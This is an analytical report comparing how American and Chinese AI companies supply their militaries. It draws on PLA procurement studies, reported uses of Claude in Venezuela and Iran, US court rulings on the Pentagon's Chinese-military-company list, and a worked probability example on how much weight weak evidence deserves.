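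Both governments are far richer than any company, but that advantage is limited because the companies know more about their own technology. China's industry ministry learned of the Log4j vulnerability from someone other than the company that found it, and the Pentagon had to rely on Anthropic to explain what Claude could not safely do. A state can punish a company for withholding information only after it learns that the information exists.

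### What refusal costs, and who would know

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company still went public on November 19, less than two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Ant's offering would have set the same record in 2020, but it never took place. This compares only one company from each country, and Anthropic had unusually fast-growing sales to help sustain it. A smaller American lab that depended on military contractors might not have survived until the first injunction.

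Anthropic could also ask a judge to review the government's actions, and it won a temporary order within three weeks of suing. But this protection is uneven. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in wartime, when a government is most likely to make such demands. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but neither Ant nor Alibaba is known to have challenged its treatment in court. Alibaba has sued the Pentagon, which suggests that it is willing to sue a government when it thinks it might win.

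Outsiders learned about the Anthropic dispute as it happened, because both sides took it to the press and the lawsuit then put their emails on record. They would probably learn more slowly about an American company that resisted a secret surveillance order, as Yahoo's case showed. In China, the public learned about the Log4j penalty from a newspaper and about the credit data from foreign reporters. A Chinese company that refused an intelligence agency's request would be legally required to keep the request secret.

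## Which companies actually supply the two militaries

Companies' refusals to work with a military are often secret, but an army has to advertise if it wants bids from companies it does not know. The PLA posts many of its smaller requests for bids and contract awards on a procurement website. These notices are the best public evidence of whether China's well-known AI companies work for the PLA.

### Mostly private suppliers, mostly state money

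McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They defined AI broadly to include drones, virtual-reality trainers and data collection as well as language models. The notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers then examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations. They classified companies that reported state ownership as state-owned enterprises and other companies as "nontraditional vendors".

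| | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The 40 and the 410 follow from the study's other figures.)

Nearly three-quarters of these suppliers are private, but state firms lead in contract value. Over the two years, the average state-owned enterprise won about $6 million and the average nontraditional vendor about $415,000. Research institutes that belong to state firms won only 121 contracts, but those were worth $132.9 million, more than the total for all 243 nontraditional vendors. Contract values are missing for about a fifth of the awards to each kind of company, so the missing data probably don't explain the difference.

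Some of these firms are also less independent of the state than "private" implies. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed, and they think many nontraditional vendors "almost certainly" have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They classify Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, as private, but its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it.

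The study covers only notices that the PLA chose to publish. Those that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. State firms are still largely protected from competition for major weapons, so they probably dominate the PLA's full list of suppliers more than they do this sample. The study would also exclude any classified contract with a leading AI lab.

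The study also doesn't show that military-civil fusion brought the private suppliers in. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors started between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy, but Chinese technology companies of every kind were multiplying then. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts on which the notices show them bidding, and state firms won 63 percent. These similar rates don't establish that competition was fair, because each notice lists at most three bidders and so leaves out the many companies that came fourth or lower.

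### Who the private suppliers are

iFlytek Digital was the most successful private supplier, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision-support software. PIESAT, which works with satellite images, won contracts for data analysis and for a simulator to train drone operators. JOUAV won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Tengden won six and also sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

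DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot are not among the private suppliers described. Location also makes it less likely that Alibaba or DeepSeek is among the organizations counted, since both have their headquarters in Zhejiang province and only five of the 331 organizations with a known location do. These findings offer little support for the assumption that China's best-known AI companies do most of the PLA's AI work.

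Two caveats apply. The notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous, so its absence from them is weak evidence of what it has done since. iFlytek Digital is also a borderline case, because its former parent, iFlytek, develops its own large language models. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. If the two are treated as one business, a major Chinese model developer does supply the PLA directly. That claim rests on award notices and ownership records, so it is much easier to check than the White House memo's allegations against Alibaba.

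### The companies that install DeepSeek

The PLA's requests help explain why small companies do well. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests were surprisingly open about sensitive aims, such as detecting American ships and submarines. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA gave so much detail to attract commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. Readers cannot fully check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

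After DeepSeek's breakthrough, many of these small projects involved its models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that the PLA requested DeepSeek-based tools in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters reported on the study but could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025).

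The winners in these cases are integrators, companies that turn someone else's model into a working system for a customer. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company. According to Cheung and Lau, its defence contracts are all for AI hardware, built mainly around Huawei's chips. So 100 Trust supplies machines that can run DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek does not have to be involved in the sale.

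Policy analyst Charles Sun described the company's later troubles in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026). 100 Trust had only 266 employees, was cleared for classified work, and said that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. In February 2026, the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Someone who saw a single plan behind everything would have had trouble predicting that a company with these connections would deceive its own army.

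Sun argues that such companies win because they can customize and deliver systems fastest. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so bidders cannot compete by having a better one. This is convincing for small software projects, but Sun overstates the case by writing that private firms, and not the state's own arms industry, are "doing most of the delivering". In the Georgetown figures, that is true of the number of contracts but not of their value. Sun also treats the 338 organizations as all the winners of AI contracts, when they are only those that won two or more.

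### Using a model without its maker's help

A PLA request for a DeepSeek model need not involve DeepSeek, and some of the most detailed requests suggest that the buyer planned to run the models itself. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 for research using DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Both models can be downloaded, so a laboratory that buys its own chips to run them has little need of either company.

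The DeepSeek model in that request was probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. If so, Meta did much of the work of building a model that a PLA laboratory wanted for military research, though nobody would call Meta a PLA supplier on that basis.

Researchers, including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had already adapted an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions, according to a paper Reuters reported on in November 2024. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop someone who had downloaded the model. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA was "very likely" using models from Meta and OpenAI for intelligence work, alongside those from DeepSeek, Zhipu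 and Alibaba.

Keeping a model closed does not entirely prevent this. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. Both American companies have contributed to Chinese military research without meaning to. If every appearance of DeepSeek in a PLA document counts as help from DeepSeek, then this use of OpenAI's models also counts as help from OpenAI.

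The House committees' November 2026 report on open-weight models has the most recent set of notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

- In October 2024, the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network.
- In May 2026, it wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax that could work on an internal network with no internet connection.
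- In July 2026, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment where personnel practise attacks on computer systems. It asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These requests clearly show that the PLA wants to use Chinese frontier models for more than paperwork. But they are weak evidence that companies supply those models to the PLA, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

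Cheung and Lau cite PLA researchers who have doubts about the models. Some warn that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, and others worry that open models could leak data or be easier to manipulate. These researchers are assessing DeepSeek much as an outside user would. But the PLA is large, and one unit could be writing sceptical articles while another works closely with the company.

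### What would show that DeepSeek helps the PLA

Better evidence would be something that an army could not get just by downloading the model. Examples include:

- an award, subcontract or paid licence that names DeepSeek or a company it owns
- a model that DeepSeek trained on military data, or gave the PLA before releasing it to the public
- DeepSeek engineers helping a military unit, or an integrator working for one, to install or maintain a system
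- a joint patent or research project with a PLA institute.

In 2025, a State Department official accused DeepSeek of providing technology services to PLA research institutions. "Technology services" might mean a team of engineers or an ordinary online account, and DeepSeek might not have known who held the account. If the US government released records of the services, they could settle which it was.

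The strongest recent allegation of direct contact concerns Zhipu. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. Open weights could explain a procurement notice but not easily repeated visits, since the weights can be downloaded without going to the company's office.

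The unit would have had good reason to be interested in Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that the US government's standards institute rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. The committees don't say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been customers, or officials asking about a model that could also be used against China. The visits justify more suspicion of Zhipu than the notices do of DeepSeek, but they don't show that Zhipu built anything for the PLA.

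### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

It is much easier to establish what American labs supply to the military. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, quotes Anthropic as saying that defence and security agencies used its models for "intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations". OpenAI has also publicly described its own classified deployment.

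The evidence about particular operations is weaker. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for its report that the military used Claude during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that made the same claim. The military allegedly used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment. The Congressional Research Service's briefing attributes the claim to "reports", so it isn't independent confirmation.

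A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question had caused concern in the Pentagon. The official was speaking for one side of a growing dispute. If the account is right, Anthropic supplied the military directly and still had to ask how its software had been used, which shows that a company can supply an army without taking part in its decisions or even knowing about them.

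More is known about Claude's role in the Iran campaign, which began on February 28, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Claude became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System in late 2024. Maven combines data from many sources and recommends possible military moves. With Claude added, commanders could use Maven to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The system could also review damage reports after a strike.

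The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites Wall Street Journal sources who said Claude helped assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before the strikes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, also attributes its account of Claude's role to press reporting. Several respected institutions have repeated the story, but they mostly rely on the same few newspapers. The story is very likely true, because it fits Anthropic's description of its military work and what outsiders know about Maven. What Claude contributed to any one strike is much less certain.

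That uncertainty matters when people assign blame. Defense One (2026) reported that questions about military AI deepened after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Claude's presence in a targeting system doesn't show that Claude picked the school or that a person failed to check a list it had produced.

A Chinese analyst has good grounds for saying that a leading American lab supplied a system used in war. But the strikes began a day after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military was relying on a company that the government was punishing, which counts against the idea that the company and the government were following a common plan.

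### How much openness explains

Frontier labs' direct supply to the military is better documented in the United States than in China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had Pentagon agreements in their own names. The closest Chinese equivalent in the published awards is iFlytek Digital. The more serious claims about Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu come from American officials or legislators.

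Greater openness in the United States probably explains most of the difference in what is publicly known about the two militaries' operations. Americans learned about Claude's use in Caracas because people with inside knowledge talked to reporters. A Chinese official who did the same would face much greater risk, and a Chinese newspaper would be unlikely to print the story. The PLA also fought no comparable campaign in early 2026, so there was less to reveal.

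Differences in openness explain less of the contrast in military contracts. The PLA publishes the names of winning bidders, while details of some American agreements became public only because The Intercept sued. Published awards therefore allow a rough comparison. The American labs appear in them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the suppliers McFaul and colleagues describe. The comparison is uneven because the four American agreements cover frontier models specifically, while the Chinese notices are mostly small purchases of many kinds.

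The way the companies release their models may matter as much as secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, so an American commander who wants one needs an agreement with the developer or with a partner such as Palantir. Palantir and 100 Trust do similar jobs for their militaries, but Palantir works with Anthropic under a commercial partnership, while 100 Trust could build a system on DeepSeek's open models without contacting DeepSeek. Even if Beijing disclosed all its contracts, it might have fewer with frontier labs than Washington does, but that would not make Chinese models less useful to the PLA.

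This explanation should become easier to test. Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict their licences. If they stop releasing their best models altogether, the PLA will have to deal with them directly or make do with older models, and contracts naming the labs should start to appear. But outsiders may not be able to see those contracts. Sun notes that Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registration databases and court records, and could do the same with military procurement notices.

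## What US courts accepted as evidence of military ties

The Pentagon can label a firm a "Chinese military company" without showing that it has sold anything to the PLA. Under Section 1260H, the law behind the label, a tie to certain parts of the Chinese state is enough, and Congress loosened the definition of a tie in December 2024. In August 2026, federal judges in Washington ruled on three companies' challenges, and the judges' opinions describe much of the Pentagon's evidence.

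### From ownership to association

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" in 1998. Chief Judge James Boasberg traces the later history in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, a 2026 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The 1998 law covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled and those the Defense Intelligence Agency had named in its publications. By 2004, lawmakers thought this missed firms helping to modernize China's military, so they added companies linked to the PLA or to government ministries, and companies that China's defence industry owned or controlled.

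Section 1260H, enacted in 2021, created a new category and two grounds for listing a company under it. A company qualified if the PLA, or another body under the party's Central Military Commission, owned it, controlled it or used it as an agent. It also qualified if it was a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, for example because it knowingly received state help through programmes that military planners had started.

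In December 2024, Congress added the words "affiliated with" to the first route and defined them as "in close formal or informal association". It also lengthened the roster of state bodies that count. Three of them appear again and again in the listings:

- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry), which regulates China's internet and telecoms companies
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (the state assets commission), which supervises the central government's companies
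- the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (the defence science agency), which coordinates weapons research.

A state can use ownership, control or agency to get a company to do something. Association doesn't necessarily give it that power, because two organizations can work closely together without either being able to give the other orders. A finding of affiliation is therefore not a claim about supply, access, control or intent, though it may be a good reason to investigate them.

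The same amendment required the Pentagon to publish its justification for each listing. Before that, the Pentagon could list a company without giving a public reason.

### Two sentences about Alibaba

The June 2026 list has 188 companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). The Pentagon's published case against Alibaba is two sentences in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The Pentagon states that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the state assets commission, and that it is a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the industry ministry.

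The Pentagon did not explain what either association involves. It could be something like the ministry's information-sharing partnership on cyber threats, from which Alibaba Cloud was suspended in 2021, or a much closer relationship. The entry also omits the White House memo's allegations, which would be far stronger grounds if the government could prove them.

Other companies' entries show how much the stated grounds vary.

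| Company | Grounds the Pentagon published |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with the state assets commission; affiliation with the industry ministry |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| JA Solar (solar panels) | State awards as a "Little Giant" and a "Single Champion" |
| JOUAV (drones) | Direct affiliation with the PLA and the industry ministry; "Little Giant" award; location in a military-civil fusion zone |
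| Geosun (navigation and mapping) | Indirect affiliation with the PLA and two state agencies; a military production licence |
| COSCO Shipping | State ownership and control; officially acting on behalf of the PLA; indirect affiliation with the defence science agency; state assistance |

China has named thousands of firms "Little Giants", meaning smaller specialist firms that the government considers promising. A "Single Champion" is a leading manufacturer of one product. Geosun's licence is evidence about supply, and the finding that COSCO acts for the PLA comes close to a claim that the PLA controls it. Alibaba's entry contains nothing as specific as either.

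The list also matches the procurement evidence only loosely. It includes JOUAV, which won 12 of the PLA contracts in the Georgetown study, but not iFlytek or DeepSeek. iFlytek's former subsidiary won more contracts than any other private supplier, and American officials have accused DeepSeek of willingly helping the PLA. One possible reason for the omissions is that the law covers only companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States.

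### How the Pentagon misread its evidence on WuXi

WuXi AppTec tests and manufactures drugs for pharmaceutical companies around the world. In August 2024 it told Pentagon officials that it did not meet the criteria for the list, and the Pentagon left it off the January 2025 list. The Pentagon added it in June 2026, saying in one sentence that the state assets commission indirectly owned it and that it was indirectly affiliated with the defence science agency and the PLA. WuXi saw the internal report behind that sentence only after it sued.

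The report's evidence that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, owned part of WuXi came from two web posts about an investment fund's holdings. According to the posts, WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund's portfolio in 2019, but the report stated that AVIC held 5.32 percent of WuXi through the fund.

WuXi calculated that the fund had owned about $200,000 of its shares, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. Boasberg called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong". He did not rely on these figures, which were outside the Pentagon's file, because the posts themselves were clear enough.

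The Pentagon's evidence of WuXi's affiliation came from a Chinese government table of approvals for using human genetic material in drug studies. The Pentagon said that WuXi had received approval for five sets of studies with universities that the defence science agency supervises, and for another at the PLA General Hospital. But the table listed other organizations, mostly global drug companies, as the applicants, and WuXi and its subsidiaries appeared only in a column for third-party laboratories. The applicant for the study at the PLA hospital was the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

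The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the universities in the Pentagon's report. Michigan was more directly involved in that study than WuXi was in any of its studies. Boasberg pointed out that, by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would also be a "Chinese military company."

He also doubted whether "indirect affiliation" is a legal ground at all. In his reading, the statute's words "directly or indirectly" most naturally apply to ownership and control, and the definition of affiliation already includes informal ties. He left the question open because the Pentagon's evidence failed anyway. If other judges adopt his reading, the Pentagon will no longer be able to rely on the first of its two sentences about Alibaba or its only sentence about Tencent.

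On August 7, Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continued, partly because WuXi was already losing customers. In November the Pentagon took WuXi off the list. In *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article for China's state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) reported that experts saw the victory as exposing the lack of facts behind Washington's national security claims. That fairly describes the grounds the Pentagon gave for listing WuXi, and the Pentagon had identified no classified intelligence to support the listing. But Boasberg wrote that he had not found the company free of any conceivable security concern, and the Pentagon removed it "without prejudice," which means it can list WuXi again.

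The Pentagon had lost a similar case five years earlier. In January 2021 it listed the phone maker Xiaomi under the 1998 law, citing the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. A judge blocked the listing that March, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it in May. Boasberg quoted the earlier judge's remark that the errors in the Xiaomi case "do not inspire confidence in the fastidiousness of the agency's decision-making process".

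Errors like these may not be typical. WilmerHale noted in June 2026 that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of Section 1260H against claims that its decisions were unreasonable. Companies with a weak case for removal may also prefer not to sue, so the companies that sued are not a random sample of those listed.

### DJI and the 1,636 technology centres

A week after the WuXi ruling, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals considered the January 2025 listing of DJI, the world's largest drone maker, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had based the listing on the law as it stood before the amendment.

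The Pentagon had to show that DJI knowingly received state help through science and technology programmes begun by China's military planning apparatus. It noted that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had recognized DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center. According to a news article in the Pentagon's file, DJI was one of 1,636 such centres, which receive tax breaks and cash subsidies worth millions of yuan.

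DJI objected that the article did not prove it had collected any of these benefits. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had, since few companies would ignore a lower tax rate available to them. DJI did not dispute that the planning agency belonged to the military planning apparatus. This concession mattered a great deal because the agency plans the whole economy, and much ordinary industrial support can be traced back to it.

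DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status as DJI and made products with military uses, yet the Pentagon had not listed them. The judges replied that the file contained no facts about those companies. They added that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

DJI won on the question of whether it contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but everything below the heading was blacked out in the public version. The lower court had not looked at the classified version and had upheld the finding using arguments from the government's lawyers and material from elsewhere in the report. Under a long-standing rule, judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, so the appeals court sent the question back.

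The court decided only that no court could uphold the finding without reading the Pentagon's reasons. The lower court may now read those reasons and conclude that they are good. News reports made the ruling sound like a bigger victory for DJI than it was. In *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, Baptista and Chen (2026) wrote for Reuters that the court had found merit in DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support the finding.

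The appeals court also did not decide whether a company must both contribute to the defence industry and meet one of the statute's specific criteria, which could matter for Alibaba. The judges assumed that it must because both sides in the DJI case agreed on this. If that is correct, affiliation with the industry ministry would not be enough to make Alibaba a contributor without evidence that it contributes to the defence industry.

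### Hesai's right to reply

Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars measure distances. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024. That October, while Hesai's lawsuit was under way, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional evidence. Hesai could not see or answer that evidence until the decision was final.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon violated Hesai's constitutional right to due process by listing the company without first showing it the unclassified material the department planned to use and giving it a chance to respond. The right applied because the listing both damaged Hesai's reputation and excluded it from some government contracts. The judges compared the case to one from 1971, in which a police chief had posted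 notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a particular woman.

The Pentagon argued that companies warned in advance might hide their ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. This worry is reasonable in general, but the government had not explained why it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The Pentagon also said that a reply would have made no difference, but the judges would not assume so. In the WuXi case, a single letter about the 5.32 percent figure might have prevented the error.

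The judges did not rule on whether the evidence against Hesai was sound. They left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

DJI also raised a due process claim, but lost. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both opinions, and the results differed because of the harms the companies claimed, not their military ties. Hesai argued that the listing automatically shut it out of government contracts, while DJI argued only that the listing broadly prevented it from doing business, which was hard for the leading company in its market to show.

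American judges reviewing such a listing ask whether the Pentagon described its evidence accurately, connected it sensibly to the statute and followed a fair procedure. They defer heavily to the Pentagon on national security, and the evidence only has to be enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. A court can therefore strike down a correct listing because an official misread a table, or uphold a mistaken one because the evidence on file looks adequate. None of these courts decided whether a company serves the PLA, so WuXi's victory does not clear it of military ties, and the finding that DJI received state help does not show that it takes orders from the army.

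### What Alibaba has won so far

Alibaba's lawsuit is at an earlier stage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, Alibaba is challenging its listing as unreasonable, unconstitutionally vague and issued without due process. It is also challenging a separate law that stops the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed firm.

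Alibaba has succeeded only against the lobbying law. In July the government agreed not to enforce it against Alibaba while Judge Eumi Lee considered the company's request for an injunction, which she granted on October 26. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) called this a win in Alibaba's challenge to the blacklist, which is loosely true. Baptista and Chen explain that Alibaba can now keep lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors, but it remains on the list.

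The lobbying ruling is therefore no evidence about Alibaba's ties to the PLA. Lee's review of the Pentagon's file, which the government gave the court on July 30, will be a better test. The WuXi and Hesai decisions may help Alibaba's arguments, but Lee sits in California and does not have to follow judges in Washington. The file could contain errors like those in WuXi's file, or serious evidence only hinted at in the two published sentences.

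### How much a common status should count

An analyst who wants to know whether a company acts on military orders needs a different test from the one the courts used. The test is whether the evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more likely to appear if the company acts on military orders than if it does not. Even a fact that fits the claim of military control perfectly is little help if it fits ordinary business almost as well.

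An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 Chinese technology companies, or 5 percent, act on military orders. That 5 percent is the prior, the probability an analyst should give to any one company before learning more about it. Suppose also that 90 percent of these 50 companies hold some official status, such as recognition as a technology centre, and so do 60 percent of the others.

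The status then belongs to 45 of the 50 companies that act on orders and 570 of the 950 that do not. Since only 45 of the 615 companies with the status act on orders, learning that a company has it raises the estimated chance that the company acts on orders from 5 percent to about 7 percent. The fact that nine in ten companies under military orders have the status is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six in ten of the other companies have it too.

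Other evidence might be 30 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, it might turn up for 60 percent of the companies that act on orders and 2 percent of the others. That would be 30 companies in the first group and 19 in the second, so the probability that a company with such evidence acts on orders would be 30 out of 49, or about 61 percent. The evidence would be missing for 20 of the companies that act on orders, but it would still be far more useful than the status that nearly all the companies share.

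The same calculation can be written in one line using odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A 5 percent prior means odds of 1 to 19. The common status multiplies those odds by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), while the rarer evidence multiplies them by 30.

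An analyst can learn more from a company's lack of a common status than from its having one. In the invented example, only 5 of the 385 companies without the status act on orders, so lacking it lowers the estimated chance that a company does so from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. An analyst could therefore sensibly use a list of statuses to decide which companies to ignore, but not which ones to accuse.

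The Pentagon often cites several ties at once. Its June 2026 entry for DJI combines affiliations, state awards and a link to a military-civil fusion zone. If three such facts were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, they would raise a 5 percent prior to about 15 percent. But a successful company tends to collect awards, subsidies and official contacts together, so the facts are probably not independent, and counting each as separate evidence would overstate the case.

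An analyst's prior belief can also make weak evidence look strong. An analyst who is already 90 percent sure that a company acts on orders will be 93 percent sure after learning about the common status, so almost all of that confidence predates the evidence.

DJI's argument about Volkswagen and Nissan looks stronger to an analyst than it did in court. The judges had sound legal reasons for rejecting it, because the Pentagon does not have to treat every company alike. But if a German carmaker holds the same status as DJI, that helps an analyst estimate how often companies hold it without acting on the PLA's orders. The figure of 1,636 is not enough on its own, because the analyst would also need to know how common the status is among companies that do act on those orders. Boasberg's point about the University of Michigan is similar, since a connection that the university also has gives an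 analyst little information.

How much a fact proves also depends on the claim. Recognition as a technology centre is strong evidence that the state has helped DJI, which is what the Pentagon had to prove, but weak evidence that DJI follows orders from the military. Geosun's military production licence would be good evidence that it supplies the military, but much weaker evidence of control, since a company may apply for one simply to win business. The best evidence that a company acts on orders would be an instruction, together with signs that the company did something it otherwise would not have done.

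### The same wording applied to an American lab

To see how broad "affiliated with" is, suppose China passed a copy of Section 1260H, with the Chinese state bodies replaced by their American counterparts, and used it to list "American military companies". This example ignores the requirement that a listed company operate in the country making the list.

OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. It has been formally associated with the Pentagon as a contractor since 2025, and the association is close because the two exchange briefings and OpenAI's engineers can work inside the military. A Chinese official would not have to show that the Pentagon controls OpenAI or has ever given it an order. Google and xAI would probably qualify for similar reasons.

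Anthropic would also have counted as an American military company under this test in early March 2026, the week the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. The military was still using its model in the war with Iran, and the company and the Pentagon were still discussing a contract. The test therefore cannot distinguish a company that obeys its government from one that is in a dispute with it.

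OpenAI would not qualify under the first route as Congress wrote it in 2021, because the Pentagon does not own or control OpenAI, and selling software to the military does not make a company its agent. A Chinese official could still argue under the other route that a Pentagon award for prototype systems counts as state assistance. But the easy case against OpenAI depends on the two words that Congress added in 2024.

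John McEntee, a former Trump White House official who lobbies for Tencent, made a similar comparison when he told Fortune that by the Pentagon's logic "Ford and GM should be classified as American military companies". He was paid to discredit the list, but his example is less absurd than he intended. General Motors has a subsidiary that sells vehicles to the US Army, so it would belong on the list under the reversed wording.

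A defender of the law could object that the Chinese state bodies have no exact American equivalents. The industry ministry both regulates the internet and oversees the defence science agency, so affiliation with it may be stronger evidence of military ties than affiliation with the US Commerce Department would be. Congress therefore had good reason to name the ministry. But the ministry deals with nearly every Chinese internet company, and the Pentagon does not specify in its entry for Alibaba which part of the ministry's work the affiliation involves.

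Companies with very different protection from the state can meet the same loose definition, so the thought experiment does not show that OpenAI and Alibaba are equally independent of their governments. Nor does it show that Congress was wrong to write a broad rule. The Pentagon might reasonably avoid buying from a company that merely could be under pressure from Beijing, just as a bank can turn down a borrower without proving he would default.

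Fortune observed that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence as a "Chinese military company." If so, Alibaba's listing is, on its own, very weak evidence that it takes orders from the PLA.

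## Do the leading labs' plans reveal what their governments intend?

A planner who fears a rival's crash programme, meaning an urgent state effort to build very advanced AI before anyone else, needs to know what the rival government wants. Neither Beijing nor Washington has announced such a programme, so outsiders often look to the companies for clues. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A leading lab says it is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
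2. Its government supports the lab, or at least lets it carry on.
3. Therefore the government is trying to build AGI.

Both premises are shakier than they look, and the conclusion can be false even if both are true.

Founders have reasons to talk about AGI that have little to do with their research. The word attracts investors and ambitious engineers, and it is vague enough that nobody can easily accuse a company of missing its goal. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies now aiming for superintelligence, based on a Bloomberg headline that AGI had become its "primary objective". In February 2025, the month of the headline, Alibaba also pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. But it can rent those data centres to ordinary customers whether or not AGI ever arrives, so the spending doesn't establish how seriously it takes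 the goal.

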